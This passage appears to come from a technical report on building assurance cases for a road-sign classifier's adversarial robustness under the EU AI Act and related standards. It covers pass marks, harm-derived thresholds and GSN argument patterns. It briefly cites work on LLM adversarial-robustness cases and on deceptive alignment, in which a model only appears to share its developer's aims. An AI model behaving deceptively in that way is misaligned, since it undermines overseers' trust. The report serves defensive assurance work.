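The renumbering has already left some references out of date. In its non-binding guide to robustness, written for use until harmonised standards arrive, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, directs readers to watch prEN 18229-2, but the new Part 2 will probably be a standard on transparency. An assurance case that cites the series therefore needs to give the part number, title and date.

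### From cybersecurity risk to harm

In prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC expects the provider to bring the cybersecurity risks it finds into the AI system's general risk management process rather than a separate one. Its draft for that process is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which also went to enquiry in May 2026.

The two drafts define risk differently. In prEN 18282, a cybersecurity risk is the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and a note adds harm to an organisation. In prEN 18228, risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Its process covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope excludes risks that organisations face themselves. If somebody steals the motorway classifier, the provider loses a valuable product, which is a risk under prEN 18282 and is outside the scope of prEN 18228. But the thief can also use the copy to design better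 stickers, which makes injuries to drivers more likely, and prEN 18228 covers that harm. The provider therefore has to work out how each cybersecurity risk could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights before carrying it across. A team that copies its list of cybersecurity risks unchanged may leave out the harm to drivers.

The probability of an attack is hard to estimate. Suppose one altered sign has a 2% chance of causing an injury before staff notice it. If the provider expects one such attack in ten years, the chance of an injury is about 0.2% a year. If it expects five attacks a year, the chance is nearly 10%. The provider has no good way to choose between these attack rates, because ATLAS doesn't include any and an attack-potential score measures an attack's difficulty, not its frequency. A definition in prEN 18282 lets providers judge likelihood subjectively and express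 it in words, so one provider could write "low" and another "high" for the same system.

A deliberate attack also has no obvious place in prEN 18228's process. None of its clause titles mentions cybersecurity. The draft includes intentional acts under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but misuse means using the system in an unintended way, and an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign is not using the system. The clause on identifying hazards and risk scenarios seems a better fit. The provider must then set objective criteria for acceptable risk, and the draft specifies no acceptable levels.

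Both drafts refer to the *state of the art*, which prEN 18228 defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This is fair to providers, who cannot adopt every new defence within weeks, but attackers can use a new method the day it is published. A provider should therefore choose defences from accepted practice and test them against attacks from current research.

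### Criticism of the drafts

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the new calendar of CEN-CENELEC's AI committee sets strict time limits on resolving comments. If a text skips the formal vote, the comments wait for the next edition. A comment sent in June 2026 pointing out that "small perturbation" excludes stickers might therefore have no effect on the first edition, which providers will use in 2027.

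CEN-CENELEC describes the enquiry as open to all stakeholders and as "ensuring full transparency". In November 2026, however, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters for an assurance case because a reviewer who wants to know why a definition has a particular wording needs to see the enquiry comments and the replies to them.

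Researchers have criticised the content more than the procedure. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough, and that there is major uncertainty about how much detail the standards will provide. It argues for standards that depend on the context of use. The argument is strong for road signs, where a useful test has to specify sticker sizes, distances and light, none of which would make sense for a system that screens job applications. But specialised standards would take longer to write because each field would need its own experts and data, and the general standard for all high-risk systems is already late.

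The Omnibus calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product laws in Annex I. The committees are to base these on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited in the Official Journal, so they will have no standard to use for Article 15 until the Commission cites one.

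## Who sets the pass mark for adversarial robustness

Goal G1 requires the classifier to read signs correctly "at the required rate", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. Somebody has to replace those words with an *acceptance threshold*, or pass mark, the value a measured result must reach, before anyone can judge from a test whether a system is good enough.

### What each document accepts

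| Document | Acceptable result | Number | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | The system meets goals stated at the start | None | Assessor |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A property holds on a stated domain | None | Assessor |
| ISO's draft of 24029-3 | For three of the five methods, a result below a threshold | None | The organisation making the assessment |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Depends on the application | None | Developer |
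| MITRE ATLAS | Not covered | None | – |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | No vulnerability detected, or a robustness target reached | None | Tester |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The system withstands attacks | None | Developer or assessor |
| BSI AIC4 | The provider tests, acts on the results and discloses the limits | None | Provider, then customer |
| ISO/IEC 18045 | No successful attack at or below a number of points | 9, 13, 19 or 24 points | The scheme sets the points and the maker picks the level |
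| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" level | None | Provider, under the eye of the authorities |
| CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 | Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria" | Not in the free sample | Not in the free sample |
| prEN 18228 | The provider's own criteria for acceptable risk | None | Provider |

The only numerical pass marks are in ISO/IEC 18045, and they are set in terms of the attacker's effort, not the share of signs misread. The EU regulation on Common Criteria certificates (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines the level by how much evaluation work it involves.

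ISO's draft of 24029-3 has the most detailed rules for setting a pass mark. For performance drops, failure rates and reliability engineering, the threshold "shall be determined ahead of the assessment". The organisation using the standard bases the threshold on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice, and has to justify its choice in the documentation. The separability and curvature methods have no threshold because ISO recommends them only for comparing models.

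If the result is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. If the motorway company's supplier allows accuracy to drop by 40 percentage points under attack and measures a drop of 35, it may call the classifier robust under the draft. Anyone who repeats the word in an assurance case should give both numbers.

It is less clear which rule applies to attacks. ISO's clause on adversarial robustness is outside the chapter on thresholds and sets no thresholds of its own. The rule for performance drops compares performance on data from inside and outside the intended domain, but ISO counts adversarial examples as inside it. The rule for failure rates fits better, with a threshold such as "the PGD attack changes the model's answer on at most 10% of images".

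The mark also has consequences after the first test. The organisation has to:

- test each part of the domain against its own threshold, so a good result in daylight cannot hide a bad one at dusk;
- set new thresholds if it finds new risks during development;
- keep testing with fresh data after deployment, against the same thresholds.

The third duty makes it harder to lower the mark quietly when the classifier gets worse.

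According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Those criteria could be numbers or a list of things to document. Clause 11.9 starts on the same page as four other headings, so it is probably too short to list values for different kinds of system. Annex A has sections of example circumstances, threats, vulnerabilities and measures, but none of example acceptance criteria. A provider should buy the full draft from DIN before assuming that Clause 11.9 sets the pass mark.

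### Why the standards leave the number out

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), sets out expectations for the AI Act standards. It gives its authors' views and is not a Commission position. According to the brief, standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, or how to measure robustness for every system. They should instead ensure that the provider's chosen accuracy thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate". The brief also notes that new cybersecurity threats and countermeasures constantly emerge.

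Measurements on image classifiers support this caution. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected AutoAttack results for 186 models trained to resist attack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD. When the attack could change each brightness value by up to 8 of 255 steps, average robust accuracy was 53% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but 32% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A pass mark of 50% would therefore be below average on CIFAR-10 and far above average on CIFAR-100.

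Changing the size of the perturbation matters just as much. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for one training method on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change to each brightness value | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 47% |
| 12 steps | 33% |
| 16 steps | 22% |
| 32 steps | 11% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. A pass mark of 30% is therefore meaningless until somebody fixes the bound.

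One bound cannot, in general, be converted into another. Bunzel also gives an average of 76% on CIFAR-10 for attacks limited to an *L*₂ distance of 0.5, a straight-line distance of about 127 brightness steps. The 8-step bound allows a picture to be as far away as 8 × √3072 ≈ 443 steps but limits each value to a change of 8, while the *L*₂ bound allows a single value to change by 127. Each bound allows changes that the other forbids, so a pass mark for one cannot replace a pass mark for the other.

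Attacks also improve. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a study that retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. A later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Another study, under review, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found worst-case results below random guessing. Talluri uses these findings to promote his own testing tool, but they come from other people's work.

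### What a number fixed in 2020 would have meant

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. In late 2020, its best CIFAR-10 model reached 65.87% with pixel changes of up to 8 steps. The best model in Bunzel's July 2026 paper, a network by Amini and colleagues, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack with the same bound. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the two papers may have used different versions of the leaderboard.

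If a standards committee had set a pass mark in late 2020, every model on the leaderboard would have failed at 70%, and four would have passed at 60%. A mark of 40% would have looked reasonable beside a well-known 2018 defence that scored 44%, but it is now 13 points below the average of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison. A committee that revises its standard every five years would have trouble keeping its pass mark up to date.

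A low pass mark would still have been useful. Four published defences on the 2020 page scored under 1.5%, although each classified at least 89% of ordinary pictures correctly. Even a 10% mark would have failed them. This suggests that a minimum score for catching defences that don't work at all is easier to standardise than a mark for adequate protection.

Small differences in test procedure can also decide whether a model near the mark passes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and uses a quarter of the test images. Its figures are about 0.5 percentage points higher than RobustBench's. If the mark is 75%, a model that scores 74.7% on RobustBench could pass under the shorter procedure.

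### Marking one's own work

The main objection to leaving the choice to providers is simple: a provider can choose a mark that its system already passes.

ISO's draft makes it too easy for a supplier to choose a pass mark it already expects to meet. If the organisation sets no threshold at the start, it must define one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A supplier could measure 62% robust accuracy, set the mark at 60%, run the formal assessment and report a pass. This would meet ISO's requirement to set the threshold before the assessment, even though the supplier already knew roughly what the result would be.

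Developers have legitimate reasons to measure robustness before setting a target. Without a baseline, they may pick a target that no known method can reach, or one so low that it has no effect. A baseline is also a good pass mark for updates, because it stops a new version from being weaker than the old one, but it cannot show that the old version was good enough.

Defenders of self-set marks can answer that the provider has to justify its choice and that someone can review it, but how much this helps depends on the reviewer. The motorway system's supplier normally assesses it itself, so there may be no outside reviewer until after an accident. The reviewer also needs something to compare the mark with. If a provider justifies its mark by saying that its classifier reaches 60% and comparable published models reach 75%, a reviewer can see that the justification is weak, provided the tests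 are comparable. There is no equivalent leaderboard for stickers on road signs.

Three steps would make the justification harder to manipulate. The supplier can give the buyer a dated copy of the pass mark and test procedure before training ends. It can derive the mark from the harm a misreading would cause, without using the classifier's score. The buyer, here the motorway company, can also set the mark itself, since it has no interest in choosing a number that the supplier's classifier will pass.

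When an outside body sets the pass mark, developers start to optimise for the test. The *RobustBench* paper welcomes adaptive attacks by outsiders to keep new defences from overfitting to AutoAttack. The 2020 page, however, describes such attacks as time-consuming and says they "cannot be standardized". If a standard fixed the attack as well as the pass mark, a supplier could pass with a defence that works only against that attack. If it left the attack open, the result would again depend on the tester's judgement.

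### Why fingerprint readers have numbers

Rules can set a fixed limit on successful attacks, as Google's compatibility rules for Android do for fingerprint and face recognition. They sort these systems into classes. Fakes may succeed in at most 7% of attempts in the strongest class and at most 20% in the middle class. The limit depends on what an attacker could gain. A system in the middle class can unlock the phone but cannot release the cryptographic keys that apps use for their most sensitive operations.

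ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard on testing for fakes, defines how to count successful attacks, and Google, which controls access to its platform, sets the limit on them. This division solves much of the AI standards' problem, because the body that writes the measurement method does not have to know how much risk every user can accept.

Several other conditions help. All the readers do the same job of deciding whether a finger or face is the owner's. A laboratory can make the same kinds of fakes for different products, so results are comparable. The phone also falls back to a PIN after several failures. Without that limit, 7% would be weak protection. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%.

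Road signs meet some of these conditions. The law prescribes what each sign looks like, so two sign readers sold in the same country do nearly the same job. A road authority that buys many systems could put a limit in its contracts, as Google does. But there is no standard set of attacks. Since testers have to design new stickers for each classifier, the contract would have to specify how to make them, including the size of the sticker, the attack's computing time and the tester's knowledge of the network.

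### Working back from harm

A mark derived from harm starts with the outcome that the carmaker or road authority wants to avoid. Let *H* be the tolerated share of signs on which an attack leads to a harmful misreading, *t* the share of signs that somebody has tampered with, *m* the share of those that the classifier misreads, and *c* the share of misreadings that other safeguards catch. The safeguards might include a map of speed limits. The requirement is

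*t* × *m* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *H*

so the classifier may misread at most

*m* = *H* / (*t* × (1 − *c*))

Suppose the carmaker tolerates 1 harmful misreading in 10 million signs, and the other safeguards catch 90%. If somebody has tampered with 1 sign in 10,000, the limit is

10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 1%

The limit is inversely proportional to the frequency of tampering, so ten times as many altered signs make it ten times stricter:

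| Signs tampered with | Highest acceptable misreading rate on those signs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100%, so no limit |

In the last case, the classifier could misread every altered sign and the carmaker would still meet its target.

A few stickers can change how robust the classifier must be. Signs should be counted each time a car reads them, because a sticker on a busy road can mislead many drivers. Suppose a million cars each read 100 signs a day, for a total of 100 million readings. One altered sign on a quiet road that 100 of these cars pass each day accounts for 1 reading in a million. Ten altered signs on busy roads, each passed by 1,000 of the cars a day, account for 1 in 10,000. If altered signs may cause at most 1 misreading per million readings, the classifier could misread the altered sign every time in the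 first case, but would have to read altered signs correctly 99% of the time in the second.

That is a demanding mark. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies about 25% of attacked pictures. If the sign classifier did the same, the safeguards would have to catch 99.6% of its misreadings to meet the target, instead of 90%. CIFAR-10 does not contain road signs, and changes of 8 steps are not stickers, so this only indicates the scale of the problem. Testing for a limit of 1% is practical, though. If the classifier reads 299 independently chosen altered signs without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 1% of signs altered in that way.

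The 90% figure also needs evidence. A carmaker may have measured it on ordinary misreadings, but an attacker can choose a place where the safeguards are weak, such as a temporary speed limit that is not on the map. If the safeguards catch only half of the misreadings caused by attackers, the limit at 1 altered sign in 10,000 falls from 1% to 0.2%.

Ordinary mistakes also need their own target. If the classifier misreads 2% of ordinary signs and the safeguards catch 90% of those errors, 2 in 1,000 signs are misread without being caught, which is 20,000 times the tolerated rate in the example. Most of these errors may be harmless, such as a momentary wrong number on the dashboard while the driver can see the sign, but an attacker will choose the misreadings that do harm. The carmaker therefore has to define "harmful" before using the formula, and apply the same definition to ordinary mistakes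 and to errors caused by attacks.

Raising robustness can make ordinary mistakes more common. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best model without such training. The ordinary model on the 2020 RobustBench page scored 0% under attack. If road signs behaved like CIFAR-10, and 1,000 signs out of 10 million were altered, the comparison would be as follows:

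| | Ordinary signs misread | Altered signs misread |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | About 50,000 | About 1,000 |
| Most robust model | About 640,000 | About 250 |

The robust model would avoid 750 misreadings of altered signs but cause 590,000 other misreadings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more dangerous the misreadings caused by attacks are. A standard that sets a high fixed pass mark for robustness but none for ordinary accuracy could lead a developer to make a bad trade-off.

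### Who knows how often attacks happen

The calculation needs *t*, but none of the documents in the first table gives an estimate of it. The drafts behind the AI Act leave the estimate to the provider.

The carmaker can collect some data itself by comparing each reading with the map and sending someone to inspect signs where the two disagree. Road authorities may also have maintenance records of damaged signs. But by the same statistics as before, showing that tampering is rarer than 1 in a million would take about 3 million independently chosen and carefully checked readings with no tampering among them. The comparison with the map would also miss altered signs that the classifier reads correctly, and those count towards *t*.

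Even good data on past attacks may not predict how often they will happen in future because, unlike dirt on signs, stickers are likely to become more common if they fool the classifier. One published design could raise *t* a hundredfold in a week, so a pass mark calculated from last year's frequency should come with a rule for when to recalculate it, for instance as soon as a working sticker becomes public.

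Another option is to set a limit on the harm from one attack, which does not require *t*. Suppose an altered sign stays up for seven days, and 1,000 of the carmaker's cars pass it each day. If the carmaker tolerates at most 10 uncaught misreadings per attack and the safeguards catch 90%, the classifier may misread the sign in at most

10 / (7,000 × 0.1) ≈ 1.4%

of passes. If the road authority replaces the sign within a day, the limit rises to 10%. The carmaker or the authority can measure how quickly staff find and replace a sign by altering a few on a closed road and timing the response. The approach also fits JRC's recommendation to set security objectives mainly for the whole system where protection of the model itself cannot be perfect.

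## Building the argument: patterns and a worked case

With a pass mark of 1.4%, a tester can judge one result for the sign classifier. The carmaker still has to show a reviewer how that result connects to the supplier records, the other safeguards and the cars on the road. To help with this, several groups have published *argument patterns*, which are GSN structures or similar diagrams with blanks for a particular system's details.

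### AMLAS, a pattern for machine-learning components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method in six stages, from scoping the argument to deploying the component. At each stage the developer fills in a GSN pattern. The method is mainly for components trained on labelled examples before use, so it suits the sign classifier.

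The top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. An explicit assumption is that those requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole car has to show. Hawkins and colleagues then divide the top claim into claims about development and deployment.

During development, the developer turns each requirement into something measurable. Overall accuracy is rarely the right measure, because some errors are more severe than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. The requirements have to cover performance and robustness, and a hollow diamond in the argument pattern shows that other types of requirement can be added. Tests, formal proofs or both then provide evidence that each requirement is met.

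For deployment, the developer argues that the component still meets its requirements once installed in the car and continues to meet them in operation. The second claim requires monitoring for errors and an acceptable response to each one.

Arguments about the training data and the training process attach at *assurance claim points*, the black squares in the diagram. Each marks a place where a reader needs a further reason to trust the argument.

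The guidance mentions attackers once, in a list of reasons why a component might receive erroneous inputs. Security requirements belong in the argument only if they affect safety, as they do when an attack could make the system miss a stop sign. But Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as good performance on inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data, and their examples are flooded roads and failing sensors. A developer could therefore complete all six stages using only images affected by rain and dirt. To cover attacks, the developer can use the hollow diamond to add a third type of requirement, resistance to deliberate alterations.

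The advice on proofs also applies well to attacks. A developer who uses formal verification has to justify the step from the safety requirement to the mathematical property. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof about tiny pixel changes to one picture provides little evidence of how the network behaves in rain. Such a proof also provides little evidence of how the network behaves when an attacker puts tape on a sign.

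The advice on test data carries over less well to attacks. In one example, a developer has a classifier for 43 types of road sign and divides the conditions into seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of partial covering. That gives 16,856 combinations, and the developer can list the ones with no pictures. Adding a 5-by-5-pixel sticker, which can be in 784 positions, would raise the total to about 13 million, without counting the different designs that could be printed on it. Testers have to search for the worst sticker because they cannot collect a picture of each one.

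### Patterns for security and for autonomous vehicles

Wheeler's *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern* (2018) includes the level of threat in its top claim, that the "system is adequately secure against moderate threats". He wrote the pattern for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, and derived it from the security case for a real web application.

The top claim rests on two others. The first is that the developer has identified the security requirements and that the system's functions meet them. This claim covers confidentiality, integrity, availability and access control, and the developer has to name the assets and the threat actors. The second is that the developer has built security into every process in the software life cycle, since a security failure can start in any of them.

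The pattern suits the training pictures well, because access control can stop a stranger from adding to them. It suits the road sign badly, because anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign and the camera has to accept whatever is in front of it. Wheeler also advises justifying an argument only once and reusing it elsewhere. For the sign classifier, this suggests dealing with backdoors under poisoning and referring to that argument from the branch on altered signs.

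*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, uses a notation of claims, arguments and evidence. It divides the top claim, that a system is acceptably safe, into a claim that the system meets its safety requirements when it enters service and a claim that it will continue to meet them. A side claim justifies this division by stating that the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour. The claim about the future matters especially for security, because attacks can improve while the classifier stays the same.

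Bloomfield and colleagues expect a vehicle to be reasonably resilient against hostile actors but leave specific threats to further analysis. They name poisoned datasets as a possible defeater for the claim that the training data are adequate. But their table of defeaters and mitigations for a machine-learning sensor omits poisoning, so the developer has to find an answer elsewhere.

One of Bloomfield and colleagues' examples shows how an argument about random faults can fail under attack. Two cameras with different detection algorithms each miss 15% of vehicles. If the failures are independent, both cameras miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask for test results showing this independence. But a sticker on a road sign is in view of both cameras and may well fool both models, just as it could mislead five cars in a row.

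The closest published argument pattern that addresses attacks seems to be one for language models. Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, use GSN to argue that a system built on such a model is robust to adversarial attacks. They present one case for programming languages, divided by language and task, and one for natural language, with separate goals for handwritten and software-generated attacks.

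Their diagrams also contain *counter-goals*, which record defeaters. When a new attack gets past a filter, the developer adds a counter-goal and then a strategy to deal with it. Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed and judge the strength of a case by how well the system copes with them. The sign classifier's case should therefore have a separate branch for detection and response.

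They also treat any input that may lead to unintended output as an attack, whatever the motive. For road signs, that would put a football fan's badge and an attacker's sticker under the same goal, although they need different tests.

Later work has not closed the gap for image classifiers. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into a machine-readable form so that software can help keep a case up to date, but its example is again a language model under attack. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contains a GSN case for advanced AI models. Its top goal rests on a list of hazardous events, and it divides the controls into development, deployment and post-deployment. It first examines deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. That threat comes from the model itself, whereas the sign classifier faces a human attacker.

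### The case for the road-sign classifier

The tree below separates the classifier from its use, as AMLAS does, includes the attacker in the top claim, as Wheeler does, and has a separate branch for response, as Momcilovic and colleagues do. In G1, the limit on harm per attack from the backward calculation replaces "the required rate" from the first sketch. The symbol ◇ marks an unsupported goal.

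- **G1:** In the conditions of C1, an attacker within the limits of C2 causes at most 10 uncaught harmful misreadings per attacked sign.
  - **C1:** The countries, roads and light conditions for which the carmaker sells the system; the classifier file with the published hash, on the car's chip; signs that at most 1,000 of the carmaker's cars pass each day.
  - **C2:** An attacker who alters signs with up to Enhanced-Basic attack potential, controls up to 300 training pictures, or tampers with a public network or library that the developer uses.
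  - **C3:** A harmful misreading is one in which the car shows a higher limit than the sign, or fails to warn of a stop sign in time.
  - **C4:** The carmaker's risk analysis, which sets the limit of 10.
  - **A1:** The attacker cannot change the software in the car.
  - **S1:** Argue over the ways to cause a misreading, and over what happens afterwards.
  - **G2 (evasion):** Cars harmfully misread an altered sign on at most 1.4% of passes.
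    - **G2.1:** The test plan includes every kind of alteration available to the attacker in C2. ◇
    - **G2.2:** For each kind of alteration in the test plan, the harmful misreading rate is at most 1.4%.
      - **Sn1:** Log of digital attacks on the classifier.
      - **Sn2:** Verifier's log for pictures with one altered 5-by-5 square.
      - **Sn3:** Record of drives past printed stickers on a test track.
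    - **G2.3:** The attacker in C2 would not find a much more effective alteration than the testers did.
      - **Sn4:** Laboratory's report, with the attacks it tried and their ratings.
  - **G3 (poisoning):** Tampering before the classifier's release does not raise the harmful misreading rate above 1.4% for any sign.
    - **G3.1:** No outsider controls more than 300 training pictures.
      - **Sn5:** Delivery records for each supplier, and the audit of access to the pictures.
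    - **G3.2:** The training method tolerates 300 poisoned pictures.
      - **Sn6:** Results of a certified defence, and of training runs with planted backdoors.
    - **G3.3:** The public network and libraries contain no backdoor. ◇
  - **G4 (detection and response):** The carmaker limits the harm from the misreadings that still occur.
    - **G4.1:** Other safeguards catch at least 90% of the harmful misreadings that an attack causes. ◇
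    - **G4.2:** Somebody finds and replaces an altered sign within seven days. ◇

The limits in G2, G4.1 and G4.2 come from the same backward calculation for 7,000 passes in seven days, and together they just keep G1 within 10 misreadings. If one limit is loosened, another has to be tightened. For instance, a carmaker that cannot show a 90% catch rate needs a more robust classifier or quicker repairs.

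C3 also closes a gap found in the check against NIST's taxonomy, because an attack that slows the classifier now counts as harmful if the warning comes too late.

### Where the documents belong

| Document | Role | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Context; check on the division into sub-claims | Terms in C2; comparison with G2.1 and G3 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Context | Support for the realism of the attacker in C2 |
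| ISO/SAE 21434 | Context | Risk analysis in C4 |
| ISO/IEC 18045 | Context; test method | Limit of 13 points in C2; Sn4 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Division of the testing work | Justification beside G2.2 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Test method | Sn2 |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Test method | Statistics and thresholds for Sn1 and Sn3 |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Test method | Attacks in Sn1 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Audit evidence | Assurance claim points beside Sn1 and Sn5 |
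| BSI AIC4 | Audit evidence | Only for the online version of the classifier |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Legal context | Only for the motorway version |
| prEN 18282 | Legal context; division of measures | Article 15 in the motorway version; headings for G2 to G4 |

A developer can take most of the test methods from this list, but not the numbers. The carmaker chooses the limit of 10, and the 1.4% follows from that limit and the claims in G4.

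The four goals marked ◇ remain. For G2.1, the team can use the taxonomy and ATLAS to find alterations it forgot, but neither lists everything a person can do to a road sign. For G3.3, a matching hash shows only that the developer received the file the publisher released, and that file may already have contained the backdoor.

G4.1 needs an experiment on the whole car under attack. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did work of this kind in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They attacked the inputs to a widely used driver-assistance system's perception and simulated various safety mechanisms to see how much each one helped. They found that timely intervention, by the driver or by an automatic mechanism, was important in preventing accidents. They also found that safety interventions can conflict, so a carmaker should not estimate the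 90% by adding up the benefits of safeguards tested separately.

The evidence for G4.2 would be the timed trial on a closed road suggested earlier, though the result might be too favourable if the staff know the trial is under way.

### A defeater for each step

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A sticker that fools the car on every pass rebuts G2. If the testers attacked the wrong version of the classifier, that undercuts G2.2, which might still be true. The developer can answer an undercutting defeater with better evidence, but usually has to change the system or the claim to answer a rebutting one.

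| Step | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker in C2 to the test plan | Somebody publishes the classifier's parameters, and a sticker that needed 15 points now needs 8 | Tests in which the attackers have the parameters from the start |
| Test plan to G2.1 | The attacker uses a method nobody listed, such as a projector at night | A second list by an outside team, and a rule for adding new methods |
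| Sn1 to G2.2 | The attack was not adaptive | A record of an attack designed for this classifier and its defences |
| Sn2 to G2.2 | The change exceeds ε or the 5-by-5 square | Proofs for larger squares, or track tests of larger stickers |
| Sn3 to G2.2 | The drives were too few, or all in daylight | At least 213 passes without a harmful misreading for each kind of alteration, in all the conditions of C1 |
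| Sn4 to G2.3 | The laboratory had too little time, or no expert in machine learning | The testers' names, experience and hours, and a second team's results |
| Sn5 to G3.1 | One supplier delivers 4,000 pictures | A cap on deliveries, or a higher limit in G3.2 |
| Sn6 to G3.2 | The certificate covers fewer than 300 poisoned pictures | More models in the vote, or a lower limit in G3.1 |
| G4.1 to G1 | The attacker chooses a place where the map is wrong | A catch rate measured at such places |
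| G4.2 to G1 | The poisoned classifier misreads an ordinary sign, so there is no altered sign to replace | A separate claim about how quickly the carmaker replaces the classifier |

The figure of 213 comes from the same 95% confidence calculation as for random perturbations, with 1.4% as the failure rate.

The defeaters for G3 show that a limit in the threat model can be wishful thinking. In the certified defence described earlier, each poisoned picture can cut the winner's lead by two votes. Even if all 500 models agree, the guarantee covers at most 249 poisoned pictures. To cover 300, the developer needs at least 601 models in complete agreement, each trained on only about 166 of the 100,000 pictures.

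The developer could lower the limit in C2 to 249, but that works only if no outsider controls more than 249 pictures. A dishonest supplier who delivers 4,000 exceeds that limit, so the developer then has to buy fewer pictures from each supplier, find a defence that tolerates much more poison, or state that G1 does not cover dishonest suppliers.

The last row of the table affects the arithmetic. In a targeted poisoning attack, the classifier might misread the genuine stop sign at one junction. Replacing that sign would achieve nothing. If the carmaker needs 60 days to notice the problem and send out a new classifier, 60,000 cars pass in the meantime. With the same safeguards, the highest tolerable misreading rate is

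10 / (60,000 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17%

G3 therefore needs a limit about eight times stricter than the one in the tree for attacks of this kind.

### Two ways to misuse a document

A tree can follow every rule of GSN and still contain a bad argument. One common temptation is to cite conformity as evidence of resistance:

- Goal: The classifier resists attacks that alter signs.
- Solution: Report of conformity to EN 304 223.

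This uses a process claim to support a product claim. The report might look the same even if the classifier were easy to fool. A log of attacks would look different, so the log belongs under G2.2.

It is easy to make the same mistake with guidance from a respected authority. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that it is neither a comprehensive assurance framework for grading a system nor a checklist. "We followed the NCSC principles" is therefore a poor solution for a goal about resistance to attack.

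The conformity report belongs at the assurance claim point beside Sn1, where it can support the claim that the developer tested each release before delivery and kept the results. That gives a reader some reason to trust the log. If the log shows that the classifier misreads 60% of attacked signs, the reader can be more confident that it performs poorly under attack.

Citing a taxonomy as proof that the case covers all attacks is harder to spot, because the mistake can be in a strategy:

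- Goal: The classifier resists all attacks.
- Strategy: Argue over every attack class in NIST AI 100-2.
- Goals: The classifier resists evasion; the classifier resists backdoor poisoning; and so on.

Even if each lower goal has excellent evidence, the argument does not support the claim that these goals together are sufficient for the top goal, and the taxonomy's disclaimer contradicts that claim. The classes are also too broad to show that the goals are sufficient. An attack with a projector at night is a form of evasion, so a developer who tested only stickers can mark evasion as covered without having tested the projector attack.

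Limiting the goal to the classes in a named edition, as suggested earlier, avoids the first problem, and further limiting it to the alterations in the test plan avoids the second. If the carmaker needs the broader claim, the author can state as an assumption that no attacker within C2 has a method outside the plan. The assumption may be wrong, but a reviewer can see it and object to it.

### How well such cases work in practice

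The car industry already builds arguments of this kind. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes ISO/SAE 21434's requirement for cybersecurity arguments as new for the industry. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a German workshop report, finds that assurance cases are heavily used in practice, based on its authors' own projects with carmakers. However, carmakers' use of assurance cases is not evidence that the cases catch mistakes.

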